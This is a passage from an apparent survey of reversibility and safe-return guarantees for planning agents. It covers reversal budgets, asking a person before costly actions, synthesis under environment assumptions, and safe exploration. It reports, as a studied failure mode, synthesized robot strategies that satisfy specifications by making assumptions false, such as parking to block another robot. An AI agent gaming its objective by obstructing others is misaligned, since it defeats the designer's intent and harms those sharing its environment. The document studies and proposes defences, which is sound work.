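PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME contains the problems it can solve in exponential time, and NEXPTIME contains those for which it can check a guessed answer in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. Most theorists believe that EXPTIME is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

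Checking weak reversibility takes little memory because the program only has to find one path back for each outcome. It can guess one action and one outcome at a time, keep only the current state, and stop when it reaches the original one. It can then reuse the same memory for the next outcome or starting state. A classic theorem allows a systematic search to replace the guesses while still using only polynomial memory. Requiring a single policy doesn't make the problem harder in terms of memory, because the program only has to reject paths that pass through another state where the policy would need to stop.

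A strong policy needs an action for every state the agent might reach, and there can be exponentially many. These choices depend on one another, because an action is acceptable only if the agent can recover from all its outcomes, and that depends on the actions available after each one. Following one path to success leaves the other branches unchecked, so a program that stores only its current state isn't enough.

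The hardness proof reduces strong cyclic planning to undoing a single action. It adds a blank state, an action that leads from there to the planning problem's starting state, and another that leads from any goal state back to the blank state. The agent can strongly undo the first action exactly when the original problem has a strong cyclic plan. Strong reversibility is therefore at least as hard as strong cyclic planning, which is EXPTIME-complete. It is also in EXPTIME, because a program can solve a separate planning problem for each starting state. There are at most exponentially many of these, and each takes exponential time, so the total time is exponential.

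The exact complexity of finding a single strong policy is unknown. The ways back from two starting states may meet in a third state and need different actions there, but a memoryless policy can choose only one. The policies for different starts must therefore avoid such conflicts. A nondeterministic program can guess a complete policy and check it in exponential time, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME. Med and colleagues did not find a way to construct a policy in exponential time, and they could not prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

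Planning domains usually describe actions by general schemas, such as loading any package onto any truck. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) studies schemas whose actions each have one outcome. If a designer can restrict the starting states with an arbitrary first-order formula, no algorithm can decide reversibility in every case, because none can decide whether such a formula is true in some finite world. When the set of objects is fixed, reversibility is decidable but complete for exponential space.

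Requiring one method of undoing that works from every state makes the problem much easier, reducing its complexity to PSPACE. The precondition must then mention every fact that the action or its undoing involves, so a computer can test the schema on one set of sample objects and apply the answer to all others. For example, if unloading undoes loading for one package and truck, it does so for every package and truck.

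### The cost of undoing an order

None of these definitions accounts for the cost of undoing an action. Canonaco and colleagues give every action a positive cost and define two reversal budgets. The weak budget is the cost of the cheapest path back after the action's least favourable outcome. The strong budget is the highest total cost that can occur under the best policy for undoing the action. If an action has several possible starting states, both budgets cover the most expensive one.

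Their example is a shopping agent that can search for an item, add it to a cart, remove it and place an order. Afterwards it can cancel an order that hasn't shipped or return one that has. Returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. If an item has sold out, adding it fails and the agent has to search again.

Adding an item has a strong budget of 1. If the attempt succeeds, the agent can remove the item from the cart, and if it fails, the agent can search for another item. Either way, one action returns the agent to the earlier state, in which it had found an item but not added it.

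Placing an order is much harder to undo, because the earlier state had an item in the cart. If the order hasn't shipped, the agent must cancel it, search, and add an item, which costs 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it before searching and adding, which costs 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. No finite strong budget exists, because each failure to add an item costs another 2 and the agent may fail any number of times. After n failures, undoing a shipped order costs 12 + 2n.

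Under the fairness assumption, the agent eventually gets an item into the cart, so placing an order is strongly reversible even though the cost of undoing it has no worst-case bound. The budgets therefore divide strongly reversible actions into two kinds. If some suitable policy contains no loops, the agent can use it to return whatever the environment does, at a finite worst-case cost and without assuming fairness, which is called forced return. If every suitable policy contains a loop, return is guaranteed only under the fairness assumption, and the worst-case cost is unbounded.

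Canonaco and colleagues arrange these notions in a lattice, an ordering by strength. Its main chain is

finite strong budget ⇒ strongly reversible ⇒ weakly reversible ⇒ not irreversible.

If the agent can strongly undo an action within a budget k, it can also weakly undo it within k, and anything possible within k is possible within a larger budget. Every weakly reversible action has a finite weak budget, since each successful path has finitely many steps. An action can be neither weakly reversible over the whole set nor irreversible, because it can be reversible from some starting states but not from others.

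The actions in the six-place world show the same chain. If each action costs 1, walking from H to the ladder has a strong budget of 1. Walking to the jammed door has a weak budget of 1 but no finite strong budget. Walking to the cliff also has a weak budget of 1, even though the agent may never return, so a small weak budget is poor evidence of safety.

### Budgets on the benchmarks

Canonaco and colleagues computed budgets for the same 20 domains. They tested 1,871 actions, 12 more than Med and colleagues, because they kept actions that change nothing. They also kept individual outcomes that leave the state unchanged, which the earlier software had discarded. These outcomes can create loops, which affect worst-case costs. For example, without the outcome in which a push leaves the agent at B, the jammed door would look as reliable as the ladder.

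| Result | All domains | Zeno Travel | Other 19 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reversible, finite budget | 383 | 0 | 383 |
| Strongly reversible, only looping policies found | 506 | 504 | 2 |
| Weakly reversible, no strong policy found | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 | 0 | 158 |
| Undetermined | 813 | 236 | 577 |

More than half of the strongly reversible actions in these tests have no finite budget, but nearly all of those come from Zeno Travel. In the other domains, 383 of the 385 strongly reversible actions have a finite budget, so the overall proportion is a poor guide to how often the distinction arises elsewhere. The results still show that the fairness assumption can hide a large difference, since the earlier study put the 504 Zeno Travel actions in the same class as actions that an agent can always undo in one step.

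When every action costs 1, the median strong budget is 1 and the highest is 2, while the median weak budget is 5 and the highest is 9. Strong reversal doesn't need a smaller budget than weak reversal. Its figures are lower because they leave out actions without a finite strong budget, while the weak figures include the Zeno Travel actions, whose weak budgets average about 7.

The researchers also tried two rules that assign higher costs to actions involving more variables; one also adds a cost for extra outcomes. The mean weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 under one rule and 19.6 under the other, but the classifications did not change. These rules are artificial, and Canonaco and colleagues say that real costs should reflect factors such as time, risk and the user's effort.

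The weak calculation averaged 46 milliseconds per action and the strong calculation 4.2 seconds, partly because the strong planner's developers didn't build it for speed. A quicker test finds a lower limit on the cost of restoring the action's precondition and can reject a budget below that limit. A budget that the test doesn't reject may still be too small. With unit costs, the test rejected a budget of 1 for 67% of the 1,178 actions that passed step 1, but a budget of 10 for only 5%.

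All the budgets come from a search limited to the variables in the action's precondition. A wider search might find ways to undo some actions with smaller budgets, or policies without loops for the actions in Zeno Travel.

### When to ask a person

Canonaco and colleagues suggest that budgets could help an AI agent that uses tools decide when to act alone. The agent could take an action with a small strong budget on its own, but ask a person before taking one that is irreversible, only weakly reversible or too expensive to undo in the worst case. The shopping agent would fill a cart freely but ask before placing an order.

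"Possible Return and Guaranteed Return" is right to base the rule on the strong budget. A small weak budget shows only that the action would be easy to undo if everything went well, which does little to protect the person who bears the consequences when it doesn't. A designer can also calculate the strong budget without probabilities, before the agent starts work.

In the shopping example, however, restoring the exact earlier state can be the wrong aim. A customer who regrets an order usually wants a refund and doesn't care whether the item is back in the cart. If home is any state without an outstanding order, the agent can get there by cancelling at a cost of 1 or by returning the item at a cost of 10, and neither action fails in this model. Placing an order then has a strong budget of 10. Whether the agent should ask first would depend on whether the customer accepts a possible cost of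 10, and the chance of the item selling out would no longer matter.

The rule also treats rare and frequent failures alike. Suppose each attempt to add an item succeeds independently with probability p. Undoing a shipped order then costs 10 + 2/p on average. If p is 0.9, the average is 12.2 and the cost exceeds 20 about once in 100,000 times. If p is 0.1, the average is 30 and the cost exceeds 20 about 59% of the time. The strong budget is unbounded in both cases. Canonaco and colleagues leave out average costs because their planning models contain no probabilities. A designer with reliable probabilities could instead limit the chance of exceeding a set cost, which is a form of threshold return.

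An agent that followed the rule strictly might ask for approval very often. Only 383 of the 1,871 benchmark actions, about 20%, have a proven finite strong budget, and the agent would need approval for the rest. An agent wouldn't use all these actions equally often, and better tests would classify more of them. But people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought, and the rule would then give little protection.

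Small budgets can also add up. If an agent takes 20 actions that each cost at most 5 to undo, undoing all of them in reverse order could cost as much as 100. A designer who cares about the total needs a limit on the whole sequence as well as on each action.

A budget also doesn't measure the harm that occurs before the agent undoes its mistake. Suppose an agent cancels a hotel booking and restores it an hour later at a cost of 1. The booking is the same as before, but the guest may have spent that hour at the reception desk with nowhere to sleep. In a model that records only the booking, the cancellation would have a low cost to undo.

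Canonaco and colleagues tested their classifications on planning problems, not with working agents or the people who would approve their actions, so they have no evidence yet on how well the rule works in use. Approval doesn't make an order any easier to undo. It mainly lets the person who would bear the loss decide whether to risk it, so the request should go to that person and explain what undoing the action would take and what it would leave unrepaired.

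## Whether the environment may be counted on to help

Under EF home the guard at G is a partner, and under forced return he is an opponent, but much of what an agent depends on is neither. People in an office open doors to go through them, not to help or hinder a robot. *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (Schmuck and Majumdar, 2015) considers a robot that moves around a six-storey building. An employee could keep an office door closed forever to stop the robot, but Schmuck and Majumdar call this very unlikely, and they think that requiring success against every possible behaviour is too demanding in most applications.

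Designers usually write down what they expect the environment to do and require return only if the environment does it. The value of such a guarantee depends partly on whether the agent itself can stop the environment from behaving as expected.

### A conditional guarantee

Synthesis is the automatic construction of a policy from a specification. In synthesis under assumptions, the specification has the form

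assumption → guarantee,

and the policy must make this implication true on every path, whatever the environment does.

Suppose the guard opens the gate whenever he chooses, and the agent gets through if it is asking then. The assumption is that he opens the gate infinitely often, and the guarantee is that the agent gets home. An agent that asks at every step will be asking the next time the gate opens, so it gets home on every path where the assumption is true. It cannot force its return against a guard who always refuses.

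The assumption doesn't specify when the gate opens, and this affects which policies work. If there were two gates and each opened infinitely often, an agent that stayed at one gate would get home, but an agent that walked back and forth between them might find each one closed whenever it arrived. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot whose opponent opens a door while the robot is far away and closes it as the robot tries to pass through. The opponent satisfies the assumption, but the robot never gets into the room.

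The paper uses GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), a popular class of specifications of the form "if each of these things happens infinitely often, then each of those things does too". For example, the agent must visit home infinitely often if the gate opens infinitely often. An algorithm can solve a GR(1) problem in time quadratic in the size of the game, whereas synthesis for arbitrary LTL specifications can take doubly exponential time.

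Someone has to choose the assumption, and can easily choose one that is too strong. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe a hardware component that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal. No design can meet this specification if the environment sends a cancel signal at every step. Assuming that it never sends one makes the specification achievable, but the resulting component might ignore cancel signals altogether. A milder assumption is that, after each request, there is eventually a step without a cancel signal. Infinitely many other assumptions would also work, and in some cases no single one is the weakest.

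Chatterjee and colleagues compute assumptions in two stages. They first remove as few of the environment's moves as possible, then require some of the remaining moves to be fair, in much the same sense as in the fairness assumption for chance outcomes. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard. At G, one fair move is enough. The assumption is that if the agent asks infinitely often, the guard lets it through infinitely often. This concerns how a person will behave, so the evidence for it has to come from the guard's habits or instructions.

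### Making the assumption false

An implication is true whenever its premise is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, illustrate this with a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

An agent at the gate could do something similar if it could hold the gate shut by leaning on it. The gate would then never open, so the assumption would be false, and leaning there forever would satisfy the specification even though the agent would never get home.

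Bloem and colleagues also describe a system that must grant every request in the next step, under the assumptions that requests come infinitely often and that no request is repeated before it is granted. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot meet both assumptions, because any second request would repeat one that has not been granted. The specification is then satisfied.

GR(1) synthesis rules out this particular trick by reading the implication more strictly. The system must keep its safety guarantees, meaning those that fail at a definite moment, for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Refusing a request breaks the guarantee one step later, before the environment has broken any assumption. But the trick works again if the system only has to grant each request eventually. Eventual return home also has no definite moment of failure, so the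 stricter reading doesn't protect it.

The implication has another weakness, even if the agent doesn't interfere. Suppose the designer assumes that the guard is never away for more than an hour, and one day he is away for two. The assumption is now permanently false, so the specification no longer requires anything of the agent, which could walk to the cliff without violating it. The recovery guarantee therefore lapses just when something has gone wrong. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which could stop serving all planes if 100 or more arrived at once. They argue that a good system should fulfil its guarantees as well as it can even when assumptions fail, and should help the environment meet those assumptions, or at least allow it to.

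### Two travellers in a maze

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show the problem in a maze of six cells. A robot shares the maze with a moving obstacle, which is another robot. Each robot has two cells to visit infinitely often.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | free cell | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal, where it starts | free cell | robot's goal, where it starts |

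Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. In each round, the obstacle moves first, by at most one cell, and the robot sees that move before making its own. Neither can enter a cell the other occupies.

If the obstacle could do anything, it could sit in a middle cell forever, and the robot would never reach the upper left. The designers therefore assume that the obstacle visits both of its own goals infinitely often. They don't know its route, but the assumption implies it will keep leaving the middle cells.

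They gave this problem to slugs, a standard GR(1) synthesis tool. In the resulting strategy, if the obstacle sets off through the middle, the robot waits until the obstacle has reached the upper row, then moves to the lower left cell and stays there, so the obstacle can never visit that cell again. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves into the lower middle cell and stays there, which shuts the obstacle in its corner. Either way, the robot never visits the upper left, but the strategy satisfies the specification because the obstacle cannot visit both its goals.

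The strategy that the designers had in mind takes turns:

1. The robot waits in the lower right cell until the obstacle has moved to the upper row.
2. It moves to the lower middle cell and waits until the obstacle reaches the upper right.
3. It moves to the upper middle cell and then to its goal in the upper left.
4. The two return to the lower row in the same way, with the obstacle going first.

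Strategies like the one from slugs are common. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) report in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* that synthesis tools often produce systems that meet a specification by trying to make its assumptions fail. The standard algorithm does not prevent this. It ranks states and derives a strategy from the ranks. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' examples, a state where the agent can still pursue its goal has the same rank as one where it can only keep the environment from meeting its assumption.

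### Keeping the environment's way open

One remedy is to allow only assumptions that the agent cannot break. Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, calls an assumption ensurable if the environment can make it true whatever the agent does. His example is a sender on a network that loses packets. No sender can guarantee delivery if the network loses every packet, so the designer assumes that if the sender keeps repeating a packet, an acknowledgement eventually arrives. The sender can't falsify this assumption by sending nothing, because it applies only if the sender keeps repeating a packet.

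The gate example can also use an assumption of this kind, namely that if the agent asks infinitely often, the guard opens the gate infinitely often while the agent is asking. If the agent leans on the gate instead of asking, this assumption remains true, so failing to get home now violates the specification. In the maze, the designer would have to replace the assumption about the obstacle's goals, which the robot can make false, with one about how the obstacle moves when its way is clear. To do that, the designer may need to know more about the obstacle's behaviour than they do.

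Majumdar and colleagues keep the original assumption and restrict the agent instead. They look for a strategy that satisfies the implication against every environment and is also non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite play that follows the strategy, the environment can still continue in a way that meets all its assumptions. The strategy of taking turns passes this test, but parking the robot in the lower left cell fails because the obstacle can then never return to that cell.

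For an environment with one goal, non-conflictingness means that the closed loop satisfies AG EF goal. This is the reset property with the environment's goal in place of home. If the environment has several goals, each must always be reachable, and the environment can then visit them in turn forever.

AG EF is more convincing here than it was as a guarantee of the agent's own return. The objection to AG EF home at the gate was that the path home depends on the guard. In the closed loop of a game between an agent and its environment, the environment makes every remaining choice, so if a path to its goal exists, it can take that path without help. The formula does not guarantee that it will, and this is the only thing the designer still has to assume. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the agent leaves it able to, both the assumptions and the agent's guarantee hold.

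### Why a condition on single paths is not enough

Adding a clause to the original specification cannot achieve the same effect, because no condition on single paths is equivalent to non-conflictingness. Suppose another robot has to get through one of two passages infinitely often. In each round, the other robot picks a passage, and the agent sees the choice and then stands in one of the two. The other robot gets through if the agent isn't standing in the passage it picked.

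An agent that always blocks the passage the other robot has just picked is conflicting, because the other robot never gets through. An agent that follows a fixed timetable, such as alternating between left and right, is non-conflicting, because the other robot can pick the passage left free.

For any single path that the first agent could produce, some timetable produces the same path if the other robot happens to pick the blocked passage every time. A condition on single paths that accepts every timetable must therefore accept every path of the first agent, and so must accept that agent. The two agents differ in what would have happened if the other robot had chosen differently, which a single path doesn't record. For the same reason, a log of one run may not show whether an agent was obstructing anyone.

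Majumdar and colleagues make the point with a pair of graphs, using the same argument that separated the working door from the sealed one.

### What the repair costs

The standard GR(1) algorithm computes three nested fixed points. Its innermost set contains states where the agent can wait as long as the environment hasn't met its assumption. This set includes parking places because the agent can wait there forever. The new algorithm, which Majumdar and colleagues adapted from methods for constructing nonblocking supervisors, adds a fourth fixed point inside the other three. A waiting state now qualifies only if some move leads closer to progress and the agent can also prevent the play from leaving the acceptable region. Parking places no longer qualify because no move from them leads closer to progress. An action must meet the same two conditions in the search for strong cyclic policies.

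The extra fixed point doesn't change the asymptotic running time. Evaluating a formula with d alternating fixed points on n states takes on the order of n to the power d/2 steps, with d/2 rounded up, so the bound is n² for both three and four fixed points. This holds for symbolic algorithms, which handle whole sets of states at once. For algorithms that process states one by one, the new method has a worse bound than the classical one.

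In practice the new method was slower. The researchers ran both algorithms on larger versions of the maze, and then on versions where the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot couldn't block it. The table gives the number of states in each strategy and the time taken to compute it.

| Columns × rows | Blocking possible: standard | Blocking possible: new | Blocking impossible: standard | Blocking impossible: new |
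|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10, under 1 s | 46, under 1 s | 35, under 1 s | 50, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34, under 1 s | 1,401, 8 s | 1,119, 1 s | 1,513, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64, 21 s | 5,799, 201 s | 3,926, 37 s | 6,000, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94, under 1 s | 2,144, 4 s | 744, under 1 s | 2,318, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397, under 1 s | 14,259, 32 s | 4,938, 2 s | 15,465, 54 s |

Every strategy in the "Blocking possible: standard" column blocks the obstacle. These strategies are small because parking takes little planning, so their times are a poor baseline. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because both algorithms solved the real problem. In the three mazes where both algorithms took at least a second, the new one took 4 to 27 times as long. Four minutes or less is a reasonable time to spend computing a strategy once, before the robot starts work. But this evidence comes from one family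 of mazes. In the only other tests, on three benchmarks without "infinitely often" assumptions, both algorithms produced the same strategy in almost the same time.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) instead keeps the standard tool for robot supervisors and inspects its output. One module checks whether a specification allows the system to win by making the specification's assumptions false. An auditor then examines the finished strategy for structural signs that it never makes progress towards the designer's goal. These checks can catch a parked robot, but the paper acknowledges that they don't prove a strategy is non-conflicting.

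### Other ways of relying on the guard

Several other approaches lie between EF home and forced return. They differ mainly in what they assume about the environment, as the gate example shows.

| Approach | What it assumes about the guard | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Possible return | he might help | have a path home |
| Plain implication | he opens infinitely often | get home or stop him from opening |
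| Non-conflicting strategy | he opens infinitely often if the agent lets him | get home and always leave him able to open |
| Obliging game | nothing, as far as the main objective goes | achieve the main objective and keep a second one possible |
| Cooperative synthesis | as little as will work | enforce as much as it can, then rely on help |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | he pursues his own aim sensibly | get home against every such guard |
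| Best effort | nothing | use a strategy that no other strategy improves on |
| Forced return | nothing | get home whatever he does |

In an obliging game, the agent has a strong objective, which it must achieve against every opponent, and a weak one, which must always remain achievable if the opponent cooperates. Majumdar and colleagues consider these games harder to win than their own, because winning doesn't depend on whether the environment meets its assumptions. That is true if the strong objective is only to get home. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) instead takes the whole implication from assumptions to guarantees as the strong objective and the assumptions as the weak one. For GR(1) specifications, this gives the same strategies as non-conflictingness. The paper also shows that the memory a strategy needs grows only linearly with the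 size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were generally exponential.

Cooperative synthesis first looks for a strategy that enforces both the assumption and the guarantee. At the gate no such strategy exists, because the agent can't make the guard open it. The method then looks for a weaker strategy that gets the agent home if the guard cooperates in the right way. The designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much help to expect, but has to read the result carefully to see how much the agent needs.

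Assume-admissible synthesis treats the environment as a player with its own aim. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the other side might do, and better against something. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) introduced a rule for games with any number of players that uses admissibility to account for the other players' objectives. As Schmuck and Majumdar state this rule for two players, the agent's strategy must be admissible and must win against every environment strategy that is admissible for the environment's aim.

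If the guard aims to open the gate infinitely often and nothing prevents him, refusing forever is a dominated strategy, so the agent needn't allow for it. The agent also can't succeed by leaning on the gate, because it has to get home, not just satisfy an implication. The rule requires the designer to know the guard's aim and trust him to choose well. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a stronger assumption than their own, which requires only that the environment reach its goals if nobody stops it.

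Best-effort synthesis applies dominance to the agent alone. According to *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), an agent that uses a dominated strategy "is not doing its 'best'" to achieve its goal. The method's main attraction, according to *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023), is that a best-effort strategy always exists. If the agent can force its return, every best-effort strategy does so, and *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) confirms that best-effort solutions then coincide with strong plans.

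*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) explains that the method can also classify each situation by what the agent can still achieve: the agent can force success (H and L in the six-place world), it has no chance of success (X), or the outcome is "pending" (B, G and C). A best-effort strategy therefore forces return where it can, and elsewhere never gives up a chance of return that it could have kept. According to the same paper, the worst-case complexity is no higher than for ordinary synthesis.

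But a best-effort strategy isn't necessarily safe. Suppose an agent could either keep pushing the jammed door or jump off the cliff at once. Both strategies are best-effort because neither dominates the other. In some environments the jump succeeds and the door never opens, while in others the door opens and the jump would fail. Without probabilities, the method gives no reason to prefer the door. Best effort is a sensible way to choose a policy when no guarantee is available, but a designer shouldn't present it as a guarantee of return.

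### Help in a form the environment can't give

Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment have some way to meet its assumptions, but Majumdar and colleagues point out that the environment may be unable to use it. Their test treats the environment as "maximally flexible", able to make any move that the model allows. In the turn-taking strategy, the robot waits in the lower middle cell while the obstacle moves to the upper right. If the obstacle must first return to the lower left, perhaps to recharge its battery, the robot blocks it, and it can't follow the path to its goal that exists in the model.

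The robot and the obstacle could then deadlock, each waiting for the other, and neither would reach its goal even though the strategy passes the formal test. The same could happen at the gate if the agent left the guard free to open it only when he was off duty. A designer can reduce this risk by including batteries and working hours in the model. Where the environment includes people, the designer should also ask them whether they can use the route the agent leaves open, since the formula treats a long detour as no worse than a short one.

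### An environment with habits

Krishna and colleagues argue that it isn't enough to require the agent to leave the environment free, which they call being graceful, because the agent still treats the environment as an adversary. They define a non-adversarial environment by two conditions. First, as long as the agent is graceful, its strategy mustn't affect which assumptions the environment meets infinitely often. Second, for any fixed agent strategy, the time between successive fulfilments of each such assumption must be bounded.

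For the cleaning robot, this means some doors open regularly and others may stay closed for good, but no door closes because the robot is approaching. The first condition excludes a guard who watches the agent before deciding, and the second excludes one who makes it wait longer each time. The robot doesn't need to know the limits.

The robot also does not know in advance which doors open regularly. Before the robot starts, the designer computes a graceful strategy for every possible set of such doors, and each strategy visits as many rooms as its set allows. While the robot works, a monitor for each door estimates how likely the door is to keep opening. The robot uses these estimates to choose at random among the precomputed strategies, and its probability of choosing each one changes as it sees more. Krishna and colleagues prove that if the environment is non-adversarial, the robot settles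 with probability one on the right strategy for the doors that open regularly.

This avoids the doubly exponential computation needed to find one strategy that is graceful and also copes as well as possible with broken assumptions. The number of strategies to store still doubles with each assumption, so ten doors require 1,024. In theory the robot may also need exponential time to identify the right set of doors, but in the tests it took no more than a few hundred steps.

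The proof concerns the long run and doesn't identify a point at which the robot can be certain. A door that has stayed closed for a thousand steps may open on the next one, so no finite record can show whether it opens infinitely often. The method also suits some tasks better than others. A cleaning robot that spends an hour at the wrong door loses only time, but an agent that tries the wrong way home may end up at X. The argument that the robot can safely change strategies depends on it still being somewhere from which it can win.

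## Whether the agent can know the way home

In the six-place world, the agent always knows where it is and what each action can do. If it lacks either kind of knowledge, a return policy may still exist, but the agent may be unable to identify it. The agent can then get lost even if nothing in the environment works against it.

### Two worlds with different ways back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that must explore to learn how their world works, such as a robot helicopter learning to fly. They represent the agent's uncertainty as a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. One of their examples has two MDPs, each with probability 0.5. In both, the agent can go from its start to a place B. The way back runs through U in one MDP and through L in the other. The agent can be sure that a return policy exists,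 but it doesn't know whether to choose U or L.

The trip to B is dangerous only if a wrong choice there is final. Suppose U and L are tunnels, one leading home and the other to a place the agent can't leave. An agent at B can only guess which is which, so it gets home with probability 0.5. If it could turn round in the wrong tunnel and try the other one, the policy "try U first, then L" would get it home in both worlds.

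The example separates two requirements that sound alike. Here π is a return policy and δ is the required level of safety:

| Requirement | In symbols | Highest δ at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| A way back probably exists | Pr(there is a π that returns with probability one) ≥ δ | 1 |
| One way back probably works | there is a π such that Pr(π returns) ≥ δ | 0.5 |

The first requirement lets π vary with the world, although the agent can't see which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore reject it and adopt the second.

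The order of the quantifiers makes no difference to possible return. If every candidate world contains a path home, an agent that picks its actions at random has some chance of following that path in any of them, so the same policy works in every world. If the candidate worlds are also finite MDPs with the reset property, every state the agent reaches has a path home. By the block argument, it then returns with probability one without learning which world it is in, though this may take a very long time. The fork lacks the reset property because it has a dead end. Not knowing the way home is therefore most harmful where some mistakes are irreversible.

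### Return on recall

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety uses two policies. The agent leaves home under an exploration policy and follows it until somebody recalls it at a random time T, perhaps because fuel is running low. It then switches to a return policy π. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a π such that

E[Pr(the agent reaches home after the recall)] ≥ δ,

where the expectation averages over the agent's belief about the world. For convenience they give the recall the same probability at every step. In their grid experiments this probability is 0.01, so the recall comes after about 100 steps on average.

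They don't require return with probability one because almost any physical system has a tiny chance of meeting a sequence of events that breaks it. A helicopter, for example, could never take off if it had to be certain of landing safely.

Moldovan and Abbeel also reject the simpler idea of listing the safe states and keeping the agent inside them. Suppose the safety level is 0.95 and a bridge has a 0.02 chance of collapsing at each crossing. An agent that crosses twice survives with probability 0.96, but a third crossing lowers this to 0.94. The bridge is acceptable for some policies and not for others, so it can't be classified as safe or unsafe without knowing the policy. In their example, two policies begin with the same action, but one is safe at level 0.8 and the other reaches a dead end with probability one.

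This objection applies to threshold return, where small risks add up, but not to forced or almost-sure return, because there the agent can visit a state any number of times without using up a risk allowance. This is why the attractor and the strong cyclic search both produce lists of states.

A third alternative is to average the candidate worlds into a single MDP and check whether the agent can return in that MDP. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that a door opens at every push and a 0.2 probability that it is bolted forever. The agent's true probability of getting through is 0.8, however many times it pushes. In the averaged MDP, each push succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier pushes, so an agent that keeps pushing gets through with probability one.

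### A bound that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking the exact safety condition is NP-hard, using a standard problem about logical formulas. The formula is a list of clauses, each containing three statements, and the problem is to decide whether some combination of truth values makes at least one statement in every clause true. They build a world in which the way home crosses one row of three stepping stones for each clause, and the agent can move on from a stone only if that stone's statement is true. The agent considers all combinations of truth values equally likely. If it leaves home and waits on the far side, it has a positive probability of return exactly when some combination makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether this policy meets even a tiny required level of safety is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be true.

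Their remedy is to use the averaged MDP but subtract a penalty for every action whose effects are uncertain. If P(s, a, s′) is the unknown true probability that action a leads from s to s′, and p(s, a, s′) is its average under the belief, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′))],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The penalty is zero if all the candidate worlds agree about the action, and it becomes more negative as they disagree more.

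At the door that may be bolted, the outcomes "opens" and "stays shut" each contribute −0.16, so each push adds a penalty of 0.32. The agent's estimated chance of return, v, then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives v = 0.6. This underestimates the true chance of 0.8, which the plain average overestimated as 1. The estimated chance of failure is 0.4, twice the true 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid worlds.

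The calculation then has two steps. The first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state, which is an ordinary MDP problem. The second finds the exploration policy that is expected to teach the agent the most, subject to the penalised safety being at least δ. Linear programming solves both efficiently. Because penalised safety never exceeds true safety, any policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe, but the agent may reject some safe trips. After every time step, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

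### A rover that stays out of craters

The first experiments used grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can descend any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. In one grid, moving east had a one in five chance of leaving no way back. With δ = 1 the agent did not move east, although there was more to discover there, but with a lower δ it did. In randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it, which tended to trap themselves early.

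The second experiment simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, covering an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, using entropy:

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
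| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a 0.98 constraint to the averaged MDP did just as badly, so the objection to averaging matters in practice. No exploration was possible with the constraint set to 1.

These results show that considering return can help an explorer learn more, though they come from one area and give a single figure for each level. They don't show that 0.70 is a good level, because entropy doesn't measure the harm of losing the rover.

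In the published algorithm, home is the rover's current position each time it plans, so the 0.98 level applies only to getting back to where it last made a plan. Over 15,000 plans, it doesn't guarantee a 0.98 chance of getting back to the landing site.

### Returnability sets

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, get a stronger guarantee by assuming the agent is uncertain about less. Their agent knows the single outcome of every action, but it doesn't know which states are safe. Each state has a safety value that must be at least h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value. The safety values of two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, so a measurement at one state is evidence about its neighbours.

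Starting from a small set of states known to be safe, their SafeMDP algorithm repeatedly enlarges the set. It adds a state only if the state passes three tests:

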